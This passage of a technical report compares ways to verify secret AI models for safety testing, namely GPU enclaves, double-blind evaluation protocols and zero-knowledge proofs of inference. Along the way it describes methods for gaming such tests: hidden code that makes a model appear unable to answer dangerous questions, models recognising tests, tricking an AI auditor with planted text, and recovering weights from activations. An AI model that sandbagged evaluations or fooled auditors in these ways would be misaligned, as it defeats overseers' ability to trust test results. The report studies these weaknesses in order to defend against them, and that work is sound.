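They trace the slowdown to two causes. One is the encrypted path the CPU uses to send commands to the GPU. Each command took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it, a difference of about 12 microseconds. One model they tested needed about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79.

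Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording the sequence of commands once and having the GPU replay it after a single command. In an artificial test, this reduced the time per step from 2.41 times normal to 1.04 times normal.

The largest slowdown with unmodified software came from a related delay between the CPU and GPU. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish, and one small model lost 34 to 39% of its speed. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker thread and recorded the commands as described above, which reduced the loss on a single GPU to below 1%. The standard versions of the serving software did not yet include the change to the copying.

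The other cause is encrypting traffic between GPUs. A model too large for one GPU has to be split across several, which exchange intermediate results over a fast connection called NVLink. Encryption reduced NVLink's capacity by 10 to 18% and made small messages take about four times as long. Better software can reduce the traffic but can't eliminate the slowdown from encryption. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 3% of its speed when split across eight GPUs and 1.5% across four.

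This loss is also larger when answers are shorter, because the GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, the 229-billion-weight model lost 14% when its answers were 256 tokens long, but only about 1% when they were 2,048. A safety test with short answers could therefore run noticeably slower. An evaluator that runs the test once can accept the slowdown more easily than a developer that serves millions of users.

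### Whether Model M fits

Each B200 in these tests had 183 GB of usable memory, so the host had 8 × 183 = 1,464 GB. M's weights take up 1,000 GB, or 125 GB per GPU if the developer divides them evenly. That leaves about 58 GB on each GPU for the text that M is processing and its intermediate results. M would not fit on a host with eight of the 80 GB H100s that Gu and colleagues used, which total 640 GB. Hopper's eight-GPU confidential mode also has a weaker guarantee, because NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance.

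Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers to a GPU at about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 GB per second in another. At those speeds, loading M would take between 13 and 36 seconds if all eight GPUs loaded 125 GB each at the same time. Hashing the file at 1 GB per second would take far longer.

A 16-bit copy of M would not fit, because its weights alone would take up 2,000 GB, enough to fill eleven B200s. The developer could reduce such a model to 8 bits for the test, but the enclave would then test a different file with a different root. Even the 8-bit M is much larger than the largest model in the published measurements, which had 397 billion weights.

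### Enclaves that span many hosts

Much less is known about larger systems. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between hosts, but they explain why these would be slower. A network card can normally read a GPU's memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other host's CPU, and then to that host's GPU, passing through slow encrypted buffers. TDISP could restore the direct route once GPUs, network cards and CPUs all support it.

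The hosts would also have to verify one another. Before one enclave sends part of M's weights or intermediate results to another, it needs to check the other's report and agree on an encryption key. TDX already includes a similar procedure for moving a running virtual machine to a new host. *Intel TDX Demystified* describes how small helper enclaves on the two hosts check each other, compare each other's security versions with the customer's policy, and set up an encrypted channel for the transfer. Running one model across many hosts would require keeping such channels open throughout, and a single compromised host could expose its share of the weights.

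NVIDIA is also making the protected unit larger. According to *Confidential AI Solutions*, its Vera Rubin NVL72 system joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single security domain that fills a rack. That could let many models larger than M avoid the slow network route. But this description comes from the manufacturer, and outside researchers need to examine a rack-sized enclave as Gu and colleagues examined a single H100. Trask and colleagues, whose 2026 pilot also used one H100, name clusters of many hosts as their next milestone.

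## Testing a model when both sides keep secrets

An enclave protects a machine's user from its owner. But a test of Model M has two users, the evaluator and the party supplying the weights, and they may distrust each other as much as they distrust the host. M's weights and the evaluator's questions share the same protected memory, and the hardware doesn't keep them apart. If the evaluator uploaded a program that copied the weights to the evaluator's own server, the chip would still sign an accurate report of that program and hide its memory from the host while it ran.

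Trask and colleagues use the Millionaires' Problem, a classic cryptography puzzle, to explain how an enclave can protect two users from each other. Two people want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. One starts an enclave with a short open-source program that takes two balances, reports whose is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. This works because both can read every line of the program and check the chip's signed report to confirm that the enclave is running it before they send their balances.

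Testing a secret model is fairly simple when the test isn't secret. *ManaTEE* (Sun and Choi) describes an open-source framework from TikTok in which both sides agree on a test script. An enclave runs the script on the hidden model and signs the scores together with hashes of the model and the script. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed using an enclave to hide the model from the owner of a private benchmark, instead of relying on a third party to host both the model and the benchmark. But the two sides may also want to hide their code, because the code that runs the model reveals its architecture and the evaluator's grading code reveals what the evaluator is looking for.

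### The double-blind protocol

Trask and colleagues propose a procedure based on PySyft, open-source software that passes code, approvals and results between the parties and the enclave. A test of M would go as follows:

1. One party rents the machine and starts the enclave with the agreed software. It gains only one power that the other party lacks, which is to switch the enclave off.
2. Each party requests the chip's signed report and checks it independently, so neither has to accept the other's verdict.
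3. The developer can supply a mock version of M that accepts the same inputs but has fake weights, and the evaluator can supply mock questions. Each side uses the other's mock to write and debug its own code. If M has a standard interface, the developer can simply name it.
4. The developer sends M's weights and inference code over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The evaluator sends test T and its grading code the same way. Either party may redact parts of its code.
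5. Each party reads the other's redacted code and approves or rejects it. The enclave runs nothing until both approve.
6. The enclave runs M on T and grades the answers.
7. The enclave releases the result to the recipients that the parties chose when they submitted the code. This can be one party or both.
8. The host party shuts the enclave down, which destroys the key to its memory.

In this order, M's weights are already in the enclave when the developer first reads the grading code. A cautious developer could send the code first and send the weights only after step 5 is complete.

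A developer that hosts the test can switch off the enclave, so it could stop a run, blame a fault and start again. If it also receives the scores, it could test many versions of M and publish the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that one leading company had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and then published the top scorer. Hiding the questions would not prevent this, so the parties also need to agree in advance on how many runs to allow and keep a record of any that stop early.

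### When the code is secret too

In step 5, each party must approve code it can only partly read. Trask and colleagues argue that this can be safe because any program consists of smaller functions, which consist of still smaller ones. M's inference code as a whole may be a trade secret, but at the lowest level it performs operations such as adding two arrays of numbers. These operations come from open-source libraries such as PyTorch, so anyone can check that the code for adding two arrays doesn't open a network connection.

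The parties can therefore agree on an *allow-list* of operations that can calculate but cannot send data out. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the redacted passages use only these operations, and the enclave confirms this to the other party when it shares the readable code. The evaluator doesn't learn how M's layers fit together, but it knows that the hidden code has no direct way to send test T to the developer. The evaluator can hide its grading methods from the developer in the same way.

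Both sides still have to trust the list of permitted operations and the tool that enforces it. Some PyTorch functions write files, so the list has to leave those out. A bug in a permitted operation could also let hidden code do something that the operation's name doesn't suggest.

A more basic limitation is that the allow-list controls where data can go but not whether the code performs the claimed computation. Because a neural network is made of simple arithmetic, a hidden passage of inference code could use only permitted operations and still contain a small network that detects dangerous questions and makes M appear unable to answer them. M's weight file would still match its registered root. Trask and colleagues say that their method can give each side confidence both that its secrets are safe and that the computation is genuine, but the allow-list supports the first claim much better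 than the second. An auditor whom both sides trust could support the second by reading the hidden code.

The method may also be hard to apply to the fastest inference software, which often uses custom operations. In the 2026 Google pilot, replacing the custom operations with open-source ones would have taken too much work, so the evaluator accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor check against a list.

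### Confining code that nobody has read

Another approach is to restrict what the code can reach while it runs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the auditor shows its code and questions to a regulator but not to the developer. The enclave runs the audit in a *sandbox*, an isolated area that prevents the audit code and the model's code from tampering with the rest of the enclave. The enclave releases only a single aggregate result. It also signs a statement tying this result to hashes of the model, the audit code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.

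The log makes the result useful to people who took no part in the test. An enclave that serves M to the public can look up the audit and refuse to load a model with a different hash. The audit enclave publishes a signed report when it starts, before it receives any secrets. If that report goes into the same log, the log will also show audits that started but never produced a score.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights, quantized to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. The table compares the enclave with an ordinary CPU server running the same 4-bit model and with a GPU running a 16-bit version.

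| | Enclave on CPU | Ordinary CPU | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper reports 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the ordinary CPU. Most of the difference comes from using a CPU, so the small slowdowns measured on B200 GPUs are a better guide to what a similar test would cost today.

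The design can also test a model that is too large for the enclave. A preparatory enclave converts the full model's weights to fewer bits and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the developer could then deploy the full model and use this statement to show that the audit of the smaller one is a valid approximation. But the statement proves only that the smaller model was made from the full one. In their own test, the two versions scored 51.4% and 58.9%, so only one would have met a pass mark of 55%, although the versions also had different limits on text length.

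*Attestable Audits* fixes the rules for one kind of audit, with one developer and one auditor. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) lets any number of parties write their own rules. The parties first negotiate a *commitment manifest*, which lists the participants, their programs and their data. It also specifies which programs may read which data and who may collect each output. The enclave locks the manifest before anyone uploads anything, rejects any attempt to replace it, and signs it with a key that appears in the chip's report.

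Each party's program runs in WebAssembly, a format first developed for running code safely in web browsers. A WebAssembly program has its own memory and cannot open a file or a network connection unless the surrounding software gives it permission. The enclave discards any program that requests permissions not listed in the manifest. The developer could therefore accept grading code it has never read, because that code would have no way to access M's weights.

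The slowdown from this extra isolation depends on the task. Multiplying a matrix by a vector took about 6% longer with WebAssembly and AMD's enclave together than on an ordinary virtual machine. Database look-ups ran at about half speed, mostly because WebAssembly is slow when a program jumps around in memory. A small network that recognises handwritten digits took 2.75 seconds instead of 2.40. For comparison, the researchers tried fully homomorphic encryption, which calculates directly on encrypted data and needs no enclave to keep it secret. It was about 100,000 times slower at the matrix task.

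None of these tests used a GPU or a language model, so they give little indication of the resources needed to run M this way. The prototype also doesn't encrypt the connections between the parties and the enclave or verify who is uploading a program. Thijsman and colleagues note that the manifest controls which channels exist but not what passes through them. A program allowed to write a result can hide a secret in it, and could also signal to someone outside by varying how long it runs.

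### What the results give away

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for security devices built into AI hardware, describes an ideal test in which each side learns only the final result. That result can still reveal some information, and the amount depends on how many different results the test can produce.

A result with K possible values carries at most log₂ K bits of information. If T has 1,000 questions and the enclave releases only the number of correct answers, the result has 1,001 possible values and carries at most just under 10 bits. M's weights take up 8 trillion bits. Even if malicious grading code could read the weights and disguise 10 bits of them as a score in each run, it would need about 800 billion runs to copy the whole file.

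The test questions are easier to attack, because a developer can learn something useful from a few bits. A developer that can see the score could submit a version of M that answers correctly only when a question mentions anthrax, and so learn how many questions in T mention it. It could repeat this with other words to find out which topics to train on. The parties can block this attack by requiring every run to use M's registered weights and the same inference code, by limiting the number of runs, or by sending the score only to the evaluator.

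Evaluators often want more than a score. The table compares three kinds of output from a test of M, assuming each answer is about 500 tokens long and each token takes about 4 bytes as text.

| What leaves the enclave | Approximate size | What the evaluator gains | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score on 1,000 questions | 10 bits | A comparison with other models or a pass mark | The topics of the test, if the developer can make repeated runs |
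| All 1,000 answers | 2 MB | A way to study failures and correct grading errors | The questions, if the developer sees the answers, and material for copying M's abilities |
| Activations from one layer for a million tokens | 16 GB | Evidence of how M reached its answers | M's architecture and some of its weights |

The model's full answers often repeat or paraphrase the evaluator's questions, so they should go only to the evaluator. They reveal little about the model's weights that an API customer couldn't already learn. However, the developer may have removed the model's safeguards for the test, and the answers may then include dangerous instructions that the public model would refuse to give.

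*Activations* are the intermediate numbers that a model calculates as it processes each token. If M has 8,192 of them per token at a given layer, and each takes 2 bytes, one token produces 16,384 bytes. A million tokens produce about 16 GB, or 1.6% of the size of M's weights. If M had 100 layers of this width, recording all of them for the same million tokens would produce 1.6 TB, which is more than the weights themselves.

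Activations can also be used to calculate weights. A typical step in a model multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights W to get an output y = Wx. Suppose the evaluator records x and y for 8,192 tokens whose input vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Writing the inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the outputs as the columns of Y, it can work out the weights directly:

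W = YX⁻¹

For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, this takes about 268 MB of recordings and recovers about 67 million weights. Rounding would make the results inexact, and the calculation would be harder if the recordings came from points further apart in the model. Still, 16 GB of well-chosen recordings would cover about 60 such matrices, or 0.4% of M.

Limiting the total data exported across all tests therefore limits how much of the weight file an evaluator can copy. It does much less to protect small secrets. For example, the first exported vector would reveal that M's layers are 8,192 numbers wide. A company trying to imitate M may also learn a lot from its activations without recovering any exact weights.

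### Access to a model's internals

Developers might prefer to release only scores, but scores mean less if the model recognises the test. An enclave can hide the questions from the developer but not from the model. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), models recognising tests is a growing problem for evaluations that look for deception only in a model's answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* lists other problems that answer-only tests cannot reliably detect, including suppressed abilities and dangerous knowledge that a developer has tried but failed to remove. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, likewise argue that evaluators need to study a model's internals to find hidden risks.

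*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. Apollo Research has suggested that evaluators could analyze a model's internals without being able to copy them, or could examine the weights in a secure room.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a system of the first kind. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* how it works on enclaves provided by their company, Tinfoil. The system gives the evaluator limited access to the model's internals, whereas earlier designs returned only the model's answers. The evaluator can record activations, or change them while the model is running to see how the answer changes. It can also see which specialised parts of the model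 handle each token and measure how strongly each part of a prompt influences the answer. Separate software restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave.

The safest approach is to do the analysis inside the enclave and export only the results. An evaluator could bring a *probe*, a small program trained to detect a pattern in activations, such as one that appears when a model recognises a test. If the probe produces one 2-byte number per token, a million tokens yield 2 MB instead of 16 GB of raw activations. But the evaluator would have to know in advance what to look for. Researchers exploring an unfamiliar model often need to look at the raw activations first, so the two sides would have to negotiate a larger export for that stage.

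Pour Demain tested the approach on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, using eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. Confidential mode made the model about 33% slower with vllm-lens and about 7% slower without it. The slowdown is larger with vllm-lens because the tool runs code at every layer, which prevents the use of the recorded command sequences that normally avoid most of the slowdown.

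Those percentages compare the same software with confidential mode on and off, so they leave out the slowdown from the instrumentation itself. In a more detailed set of timings, apparently from another model, a task took 0.445 seconds with standard software and no confidential mode, and 2.168 seconds with vllm-lens and confidential mode. Most of this almost fivefold slowdown came from the lost recordings. McCann-Sayles and Verma think software could limit the slowdown to the layers the evaluator wants to examine. Even without that improvement, an evaluator could probably tolerate the slowdown for a few thousand prompts.

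The result shows that existing interpretability tools can run in an enclave on a model nearly as large as M, but not that the export controls would stop a determined evaluator from extracting weights. GLM-5.1's weights are public anyway. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which proposes a similar system, says that the enclave hardware is ready for use but that the layer giving evaluators controlled access to the internals still has to be built and tested.

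### Longer audits and an AI auditor

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the secure auditing systems in use fall short of what is possible. One obstacle is that engineers have so far designed a new protocol for each kind of audit. An audit of M might need one enclave to reduce the model to 8 bits, another to test it, and a third to serve it to users. Each enclave has to verify the one before it, and different parties may supply the inputs.

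*Cove*, a framework presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, provides reusable parts for such chains. Each stage is an attested computation, and developers can combine stages into a longer audit without redesigning the checks between them. *Cove* describes three uses: running a model with proof of its tested abilities, running a confidential benchmark, and letting two parties verify each other's capabilities. The published code works on Intel's TDX and was demonstrated on the confidential benchmark. That demonstration didn't cover the other two uses, which show what the framework can express.

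All of these designs still need a program that can decide what to report. Deciding is easy when a test has fixed answers, but not when the auditor wants to know whether a developer's private logs show training on forbidden data. A person could judge this by reading the logs, but the developer may not want anyone to see them.

One proposal is to put an openly available language model in the enclave as the auditor. Both sides sign a plan that specifies the model, its instructions and the permitted output. The model then reads the private material and releases only that output. A simple program can check the output and restrict it to one bit, such as yes or no. A weekly check could then release at most 52 bits a year through its answers, even if the model malfunctions.

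The answer is only as reliable as the model. Because the model is openly available, a dishonest developer can run its own copy, search for text that tricks the model into answering "no", and hide that text in the logs. The plan could make this harder by listing several models and having the enclave choose one at random, since the text would then have to fool all of them. Each side could also add its own secret filter to detect such text.

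The model may also flag an honest developer by mistake, so the proposal includes an appeal, in which the developer submits further evidence to the enclave and the model reassesses the case. A public log records successful and failed appeals without revealing the private material. A developer that kept changing its evidence until an appeal succeeded would leave a long series of rejections in the log.

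Even a correct answer covers only the material the developer puts into the enclave, and the developer could keep a second set of logs elsewhere. Under the proposal, a human auditor would visit regularly, with wide access to the developer's systems, to confirm that the enclave still receives the real logs and to look for new questions to ask. These visits require more trust between the two sides than a test of a single model does.

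A published working demonstration of the proposal runs in a Tinfoil enclave. In its example, a company may ask what share of a user's conversations are about work, and it receives only the totals. The demonstration isn't yet secure, because anyone can log in as either party and see both sides' data.

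## Zero-knowledge proofs about a model

Every enclave design relies on a chip maker to protect its keys and certify only genuine chips. A *zero-knowledge proof* doesn't require that trust. The developer runs M on its own servers, which the weights never leave, and then computes a proof, a file that others can check to confirm that the committed weights produced a given answer.

*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists three properties that a zero-knowledge proof must have. *Completeness* means an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. *Soundness* means a dishonest prover cannot convince the verifier of a false statement, except with negligible probability. *Zero knowledge* means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Most of the systems below aim to produce a *zkSNARK*, a zero-knowledge proof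 that is short, quick to check and contained in a single file, so the prover and verifier don't have to exchange messages.

### A proof for one small layer

A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear rule. Take a layer with two inputs, 5 and 4, and four secret weights in two rows, (2, −3) and (1, 4). It calculates two sums:

2 × 5 − 3 × 4 = −2

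1 × 5 + 4 × 4 = 21

The non-linear rule in this layer, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the output is (0, 21).

Proof systems do this arithmetic in a *finite field*, a set of whole numbers that wrap around at a prime, as hours do on a clock. If the prime is 97, −2 becomes 95.

The prover first commits to the four weights and to the sums 95 and 21. The verifier then picks a random number r, say 10. Adding 10 times the second row of weights to the first gives the combined weights (12, 37). If both sums are correct, the combined weights applied to the inputs must equal the first sum plus 10 times the second:

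12 × 5 + 37 × 4 = 208

95 + 10 × 21 = 305

Both 208 and 305 leave a remainder of 14 when divided by 97, so the check passes. This equation checks both sums at once, and in a real layer one equation can check thousands.

If the prover had committed to 95 and 22 instead, the second line would give 315, which leaves a remainder of 24, and the check would fail. Any false pair of sums passes for at most one of the 97 possible values of r. The prover has to commit before it learns r, because if it knew that r would be 10, it could commit to 85 and 22, which also give 305.

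ReLU is not a sum or a product, so the prover uses a public table of its correct outputs. In this table, the numbers 0 to 48 stand for themselves, and 49 to 96 stand for negative numbers, which ReLU maps to 0. The prover shows that the pairs (95, 0) and (21, 21) are rows of the table.

So far this hides very little. If the verifier saw the combined weights (12, 37) for r = 10 and (22, 77) for r = 20, it could subtract one pair from the other and work out all four weights. A zero-knowledge system therefore adds random masks to the numbers it reveals, and it uses a type of commitment that lets the prover demonstrate facts about combinations of hidden numbers without revealing those numbers. The proof then shows that the prover knows four weights that match the commitment and turn (5, 4) into (0, 21). The verifier can still deduce from the output that 5 times the third weight plus 4 times the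 fourth makes 21, because zero knowledge doesn't hide what the result implies.

### From one layer to a language model

A proof that anyone can check later has no live verifier to pick r. The prover instead calculates r by hashing everything it has committed to so far, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. A dishonest prover could then try false versions until the hash produced an r that let one pass, which would take only about a hundred attempts with a prime of 97. Real systems choose r from a far larger set. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a system that picks r from about 2^124 numbers, and calculates that a false proof has at most a 2^−103 chance of passing.

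Wrapping around also gives a prover a way to cheat. With a prime of 97, a sum of 118 looks the same as 21, so a prover could change the calculation and still satisfy the equations. The proof must also show that every number stays within a range where wrapping cannot happen. Solberg uses a prime close to 2^31. A sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit integers can reach 2^29, which leaves little room.

*NanoZK* (2026) identifies the steps of a language model that are hard to express as field arithmetic, including softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to one, and the normalisation that keeps numbers at a steady scale. Solberg handles these with lookup tables too. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, his proof involves about 600 billion committed numbers and 700 billion lookups. That is too much to fit in memory, so his software works through the model one layer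 at a time.

### From minutes per pass to 110 tokens per second

Researchers first applied these proofs to questions of AI oversight using much smaller models. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proved that a model produced given outputs on a public dataset. They combined the proofs into an attestation that a model with fixed, private weights had reached a stated accuracy or fairness score. This is the property claim from the table of four claims, and verifying it doesn't require trusting the developer's arithmetic.

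*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to training. The developer publishes hashes of its dataset and weights, then proves that honest training on the hidden data produced the hidden weights. An auditor can then send any function of the data and weights, and the developer returns the result with a second proof. That proof hashes the weights again to show that they came from training. The method reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect whether somebody tampered with the data before training.

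In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues published zkLLM, the first zero-knowledge proof system for large language models. According to *DiFR* (2025), zkLLM needed 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-weight Llama model and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. *DiFR* also cites an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days to prove. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, but a model can process a finished text in a single pass, and newer systems prove the whole text together.

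In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues generated a proof for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. *DiFR* reports that ZKTorch, a more general tool, took about 2,646 seconds per token on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. Longer texts take less time per token to prove. In tests on two sizes of GPT-2, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that going from 4 tokens to 32 raised proving time by only about 1.8 times. The precision of the weights affected proving time much less than the length of the text did.

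On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It proved inference by Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion weights, the largest in the measurements discussed here. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, meaning that each token passes through only some of the weights, in this case about 17 billion. The prover skips the rest, which makes such a large model manageable. The table compares FlashProve with zkLLM and Sable. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, and the FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

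| | zkLLM (2024) | Sable (2026) | FlashProve (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights |
| Proving time | 388 s for one pass | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | About 9 s per 1,024-token request, averaged over a batch |
| Proof size | 183 kB | 141 MB | 18.8 MB |
| Checking time on a CPU or similar | 2.4 s | 19 s | 17 s |
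| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, so a million tokens take about 2.5 GPU-hours, or about $8 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Solberg puts Sable's cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or roughly $16 per million. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same Maverick model.

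The start-up Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model but has not published its code, according to Infobae. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results. The code for FlashProve and Sable is public, so outsiders can repeat their measurements.

Proving time for M depends mostly on how many weights each token uses. Suppose M is a mixture of experts that uses 40 billion weights per token, and proving time rises in proportion to that number. One H100 would then prove about 44 tokens per second. A test of 1,000 questions, with 1,024 tokens for each question and its answer together, would take about six and a half hours. If each proof were as large as Maverick's, the evaluator would receive 19 GB of proofs and spend nearly five hours checking them on one machine. The developer would also have to commit to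 M's weights beforehand, which took 39 minutes for Maverick and might take about 100 minutes for M. A developer could easily do all this for one safety test.

Proving every answer to every user would cost far more. Anthropic found that proving took 70 to 95 times the GPU time that ordinary serving software needs to process the same text. The ratio would probably be lower for a real service, because the comparison was with reading a prompt, which takes less GPU time per token than writing an answer. Proving every answer would still multiply a developer's largest running cost.

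### Rounding and the model that users get

These proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Commercial services use *floating-point* arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order in which a GPU adds the numbers. That order changes with the software and with how many other requests the GPU is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two likely tokens the model picks, and the model then generates every later token from different text.

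Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that in Anthropic's tests, none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's top choice at every position. On two sets of Wikipedia text, the integer model's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If 7% of tokens differed at random, a 100-token reply would match in full less than once in a thousand attempts, so the lack of full matches isn't surprising. An honest developer that served M with ordinary floating-point software therefore couldn't prove most of its answers.

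The developer could serve the integer version instead. Solberg's integer version of the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 agreed with the original's top choice at 86.3% of positions. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Users might not notice the change, but these are small models, and nobody knows how M would fare on harder tasks.

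For a safety test, the parties could register the integer version in the same way as a quantized one, because Solberg's conversion program always produces the same integer model from the same weights.

Another option is to loosen the check. FlashProve has a setting that accepts tokens other than the model's top choice, within chosen limits. Ticong points out that such a proof doesn't establish how the text was generated. Another model might often choose tokens within the limits, so the parties would have to measure how often a substitute model passes before relying on the check.

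### What a proof adds and what it leaves open

The main advantage of a zero-knowledge proof over an enclave is that neither the host nor the chip maker can forge a result, and there is no signing key to steal. A verifier can also check a proof years later without special hardware, provided the cryptography is still secure. NanoZK relies on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve, whereas FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions, which are thought to be safer against quantum attacks.

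The verifier still has to trust the checking software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a tool for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol has all three required properties. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly, so somebody has to compare them by hand. This is less work than auditing a processor with secret firmware and requires no cooperation from a manufacturer.

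These systems still reveal some information about the model. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and the time it takes to make a proof might reveal something about the weights. Anthropic left that risk for later work. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. He recommends the current version only for open models.

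**A proof also applies only to the committed weights and the answers it covers.** It doesn't show that the commitment belongs to M, so a customer who gets the commitment from the company that supplies the answers has no independent evidence of which model it refers to. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the next one after a given text. An optional setting checks a whole reply with no measurable loss of speed, but a shortened reply still passes.

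A developer could therefore prove that M produced all 1,000 answers in a safety test, then serve a different model to the public. Requiring a proof for every public answer would prevent this, since each user could check the answer they received. A company might still generate its answers with a cheap model and try to construct proofs for them afterwards. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) argues that producing a valid record of M's calculation after the fact costs at least as much as running M honestly, so a company would save no money by cheating. That argument doesn't apply to a government that wants to conceal a second model and is willing to pay for both.

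A verifier could reduce the computation needed by demanding proofs for only a random sample of past answers. If the developer had to prove one answer in a thousand, even a 95-fold overhead would add less than 10% to its total computation. The developer would have to produce every answer in a way it could later prove, because it wouldn't know which ones the verifier would pick.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly matches the method to the use. It recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits, where the verifier wants evidence that rests on cryptography alone and can be checked again later. For services that handle a constant stream of requests, it prefers sampling, or enclaves if the parties accept the hardware.

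### Hiding the questions from the developer

A zero-knowledge proof hides the prover's secrets from the verifier, but the prover has to see the test questions to run the model on them. South and colleagues therefore used public inputs. An evaluator that wants to reuse a test would need another way to keep the questions secret from the prover.

Two cryptographic methods can hide the questions without an enclave. In *secure multi-party computation*, the developer and the evaluator split their secrets into random-looking shares and calculate the answer together, so neither sees the other's data. With homomorphic encryption, the developer would run M on encrypted questions and return answers that only the evaluator could read. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes the overhead of both methods as significant and attributes much of it, for multi-party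 computation, to the messages that the parties exchange. Thijsman and colleagues measured a 100,000-fold slowdown for homomorphic encryption, at which a one-second calculation would take more than a day. Neither method by itself stops the developer from using the wrong weights, so the evaluator would also need a proof. Enclaves remain far more practical for a double-blind test of M.

### Proving only part of the calculation

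If a full proof takes too much computation, the prover can commit to every intermediate result and prove only the parts that the verifier picks. The random-path scheme in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a complete run of the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, and 12 milliseconds to check. zkLLM took more than six minutes to produce a proof for the same model. The faster scheme is less secret because the verifier receives the actual weights along the path, so each check of M would reveal another small piece of the model. A random path can also miss an error that affects only a few numbers.

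Song's design keeps the weights hidden and avoids the integer version. The developer serves M with its normal floating-point software, which records intermediate results. Afterwards the prover commits to the record, and a hash of the commitment selects which blocks of the calculation to prove. For each selected block, the proof recalculates the output from the recorded inputs and confirms that the recorded output is within the rounding error expected for that operation. Because each check starts from recorded inputs, rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer. In about 3.8 million comparisons on five models, no honest result fell outside the limits.

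The number of samples depends on how much cheating the verifier will tolerate. By default, the design catches a provider that falsifies at least half of the computing work or half of the tokens. If half of the blocks are false, each sample has a 0.5 probability of missing the fraud, and the probability that 105 samples all miss it is about 2^−105. The margin is this large because a cheating provider can keep altering its record until the hash selects only honest blocks, and the design allows for 2^64 such attempts. Song takes 105 samples from each of three groups, 315 in total. Lowering the threshold from one half to one tenth raises the total to 2,073 samples, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much work.

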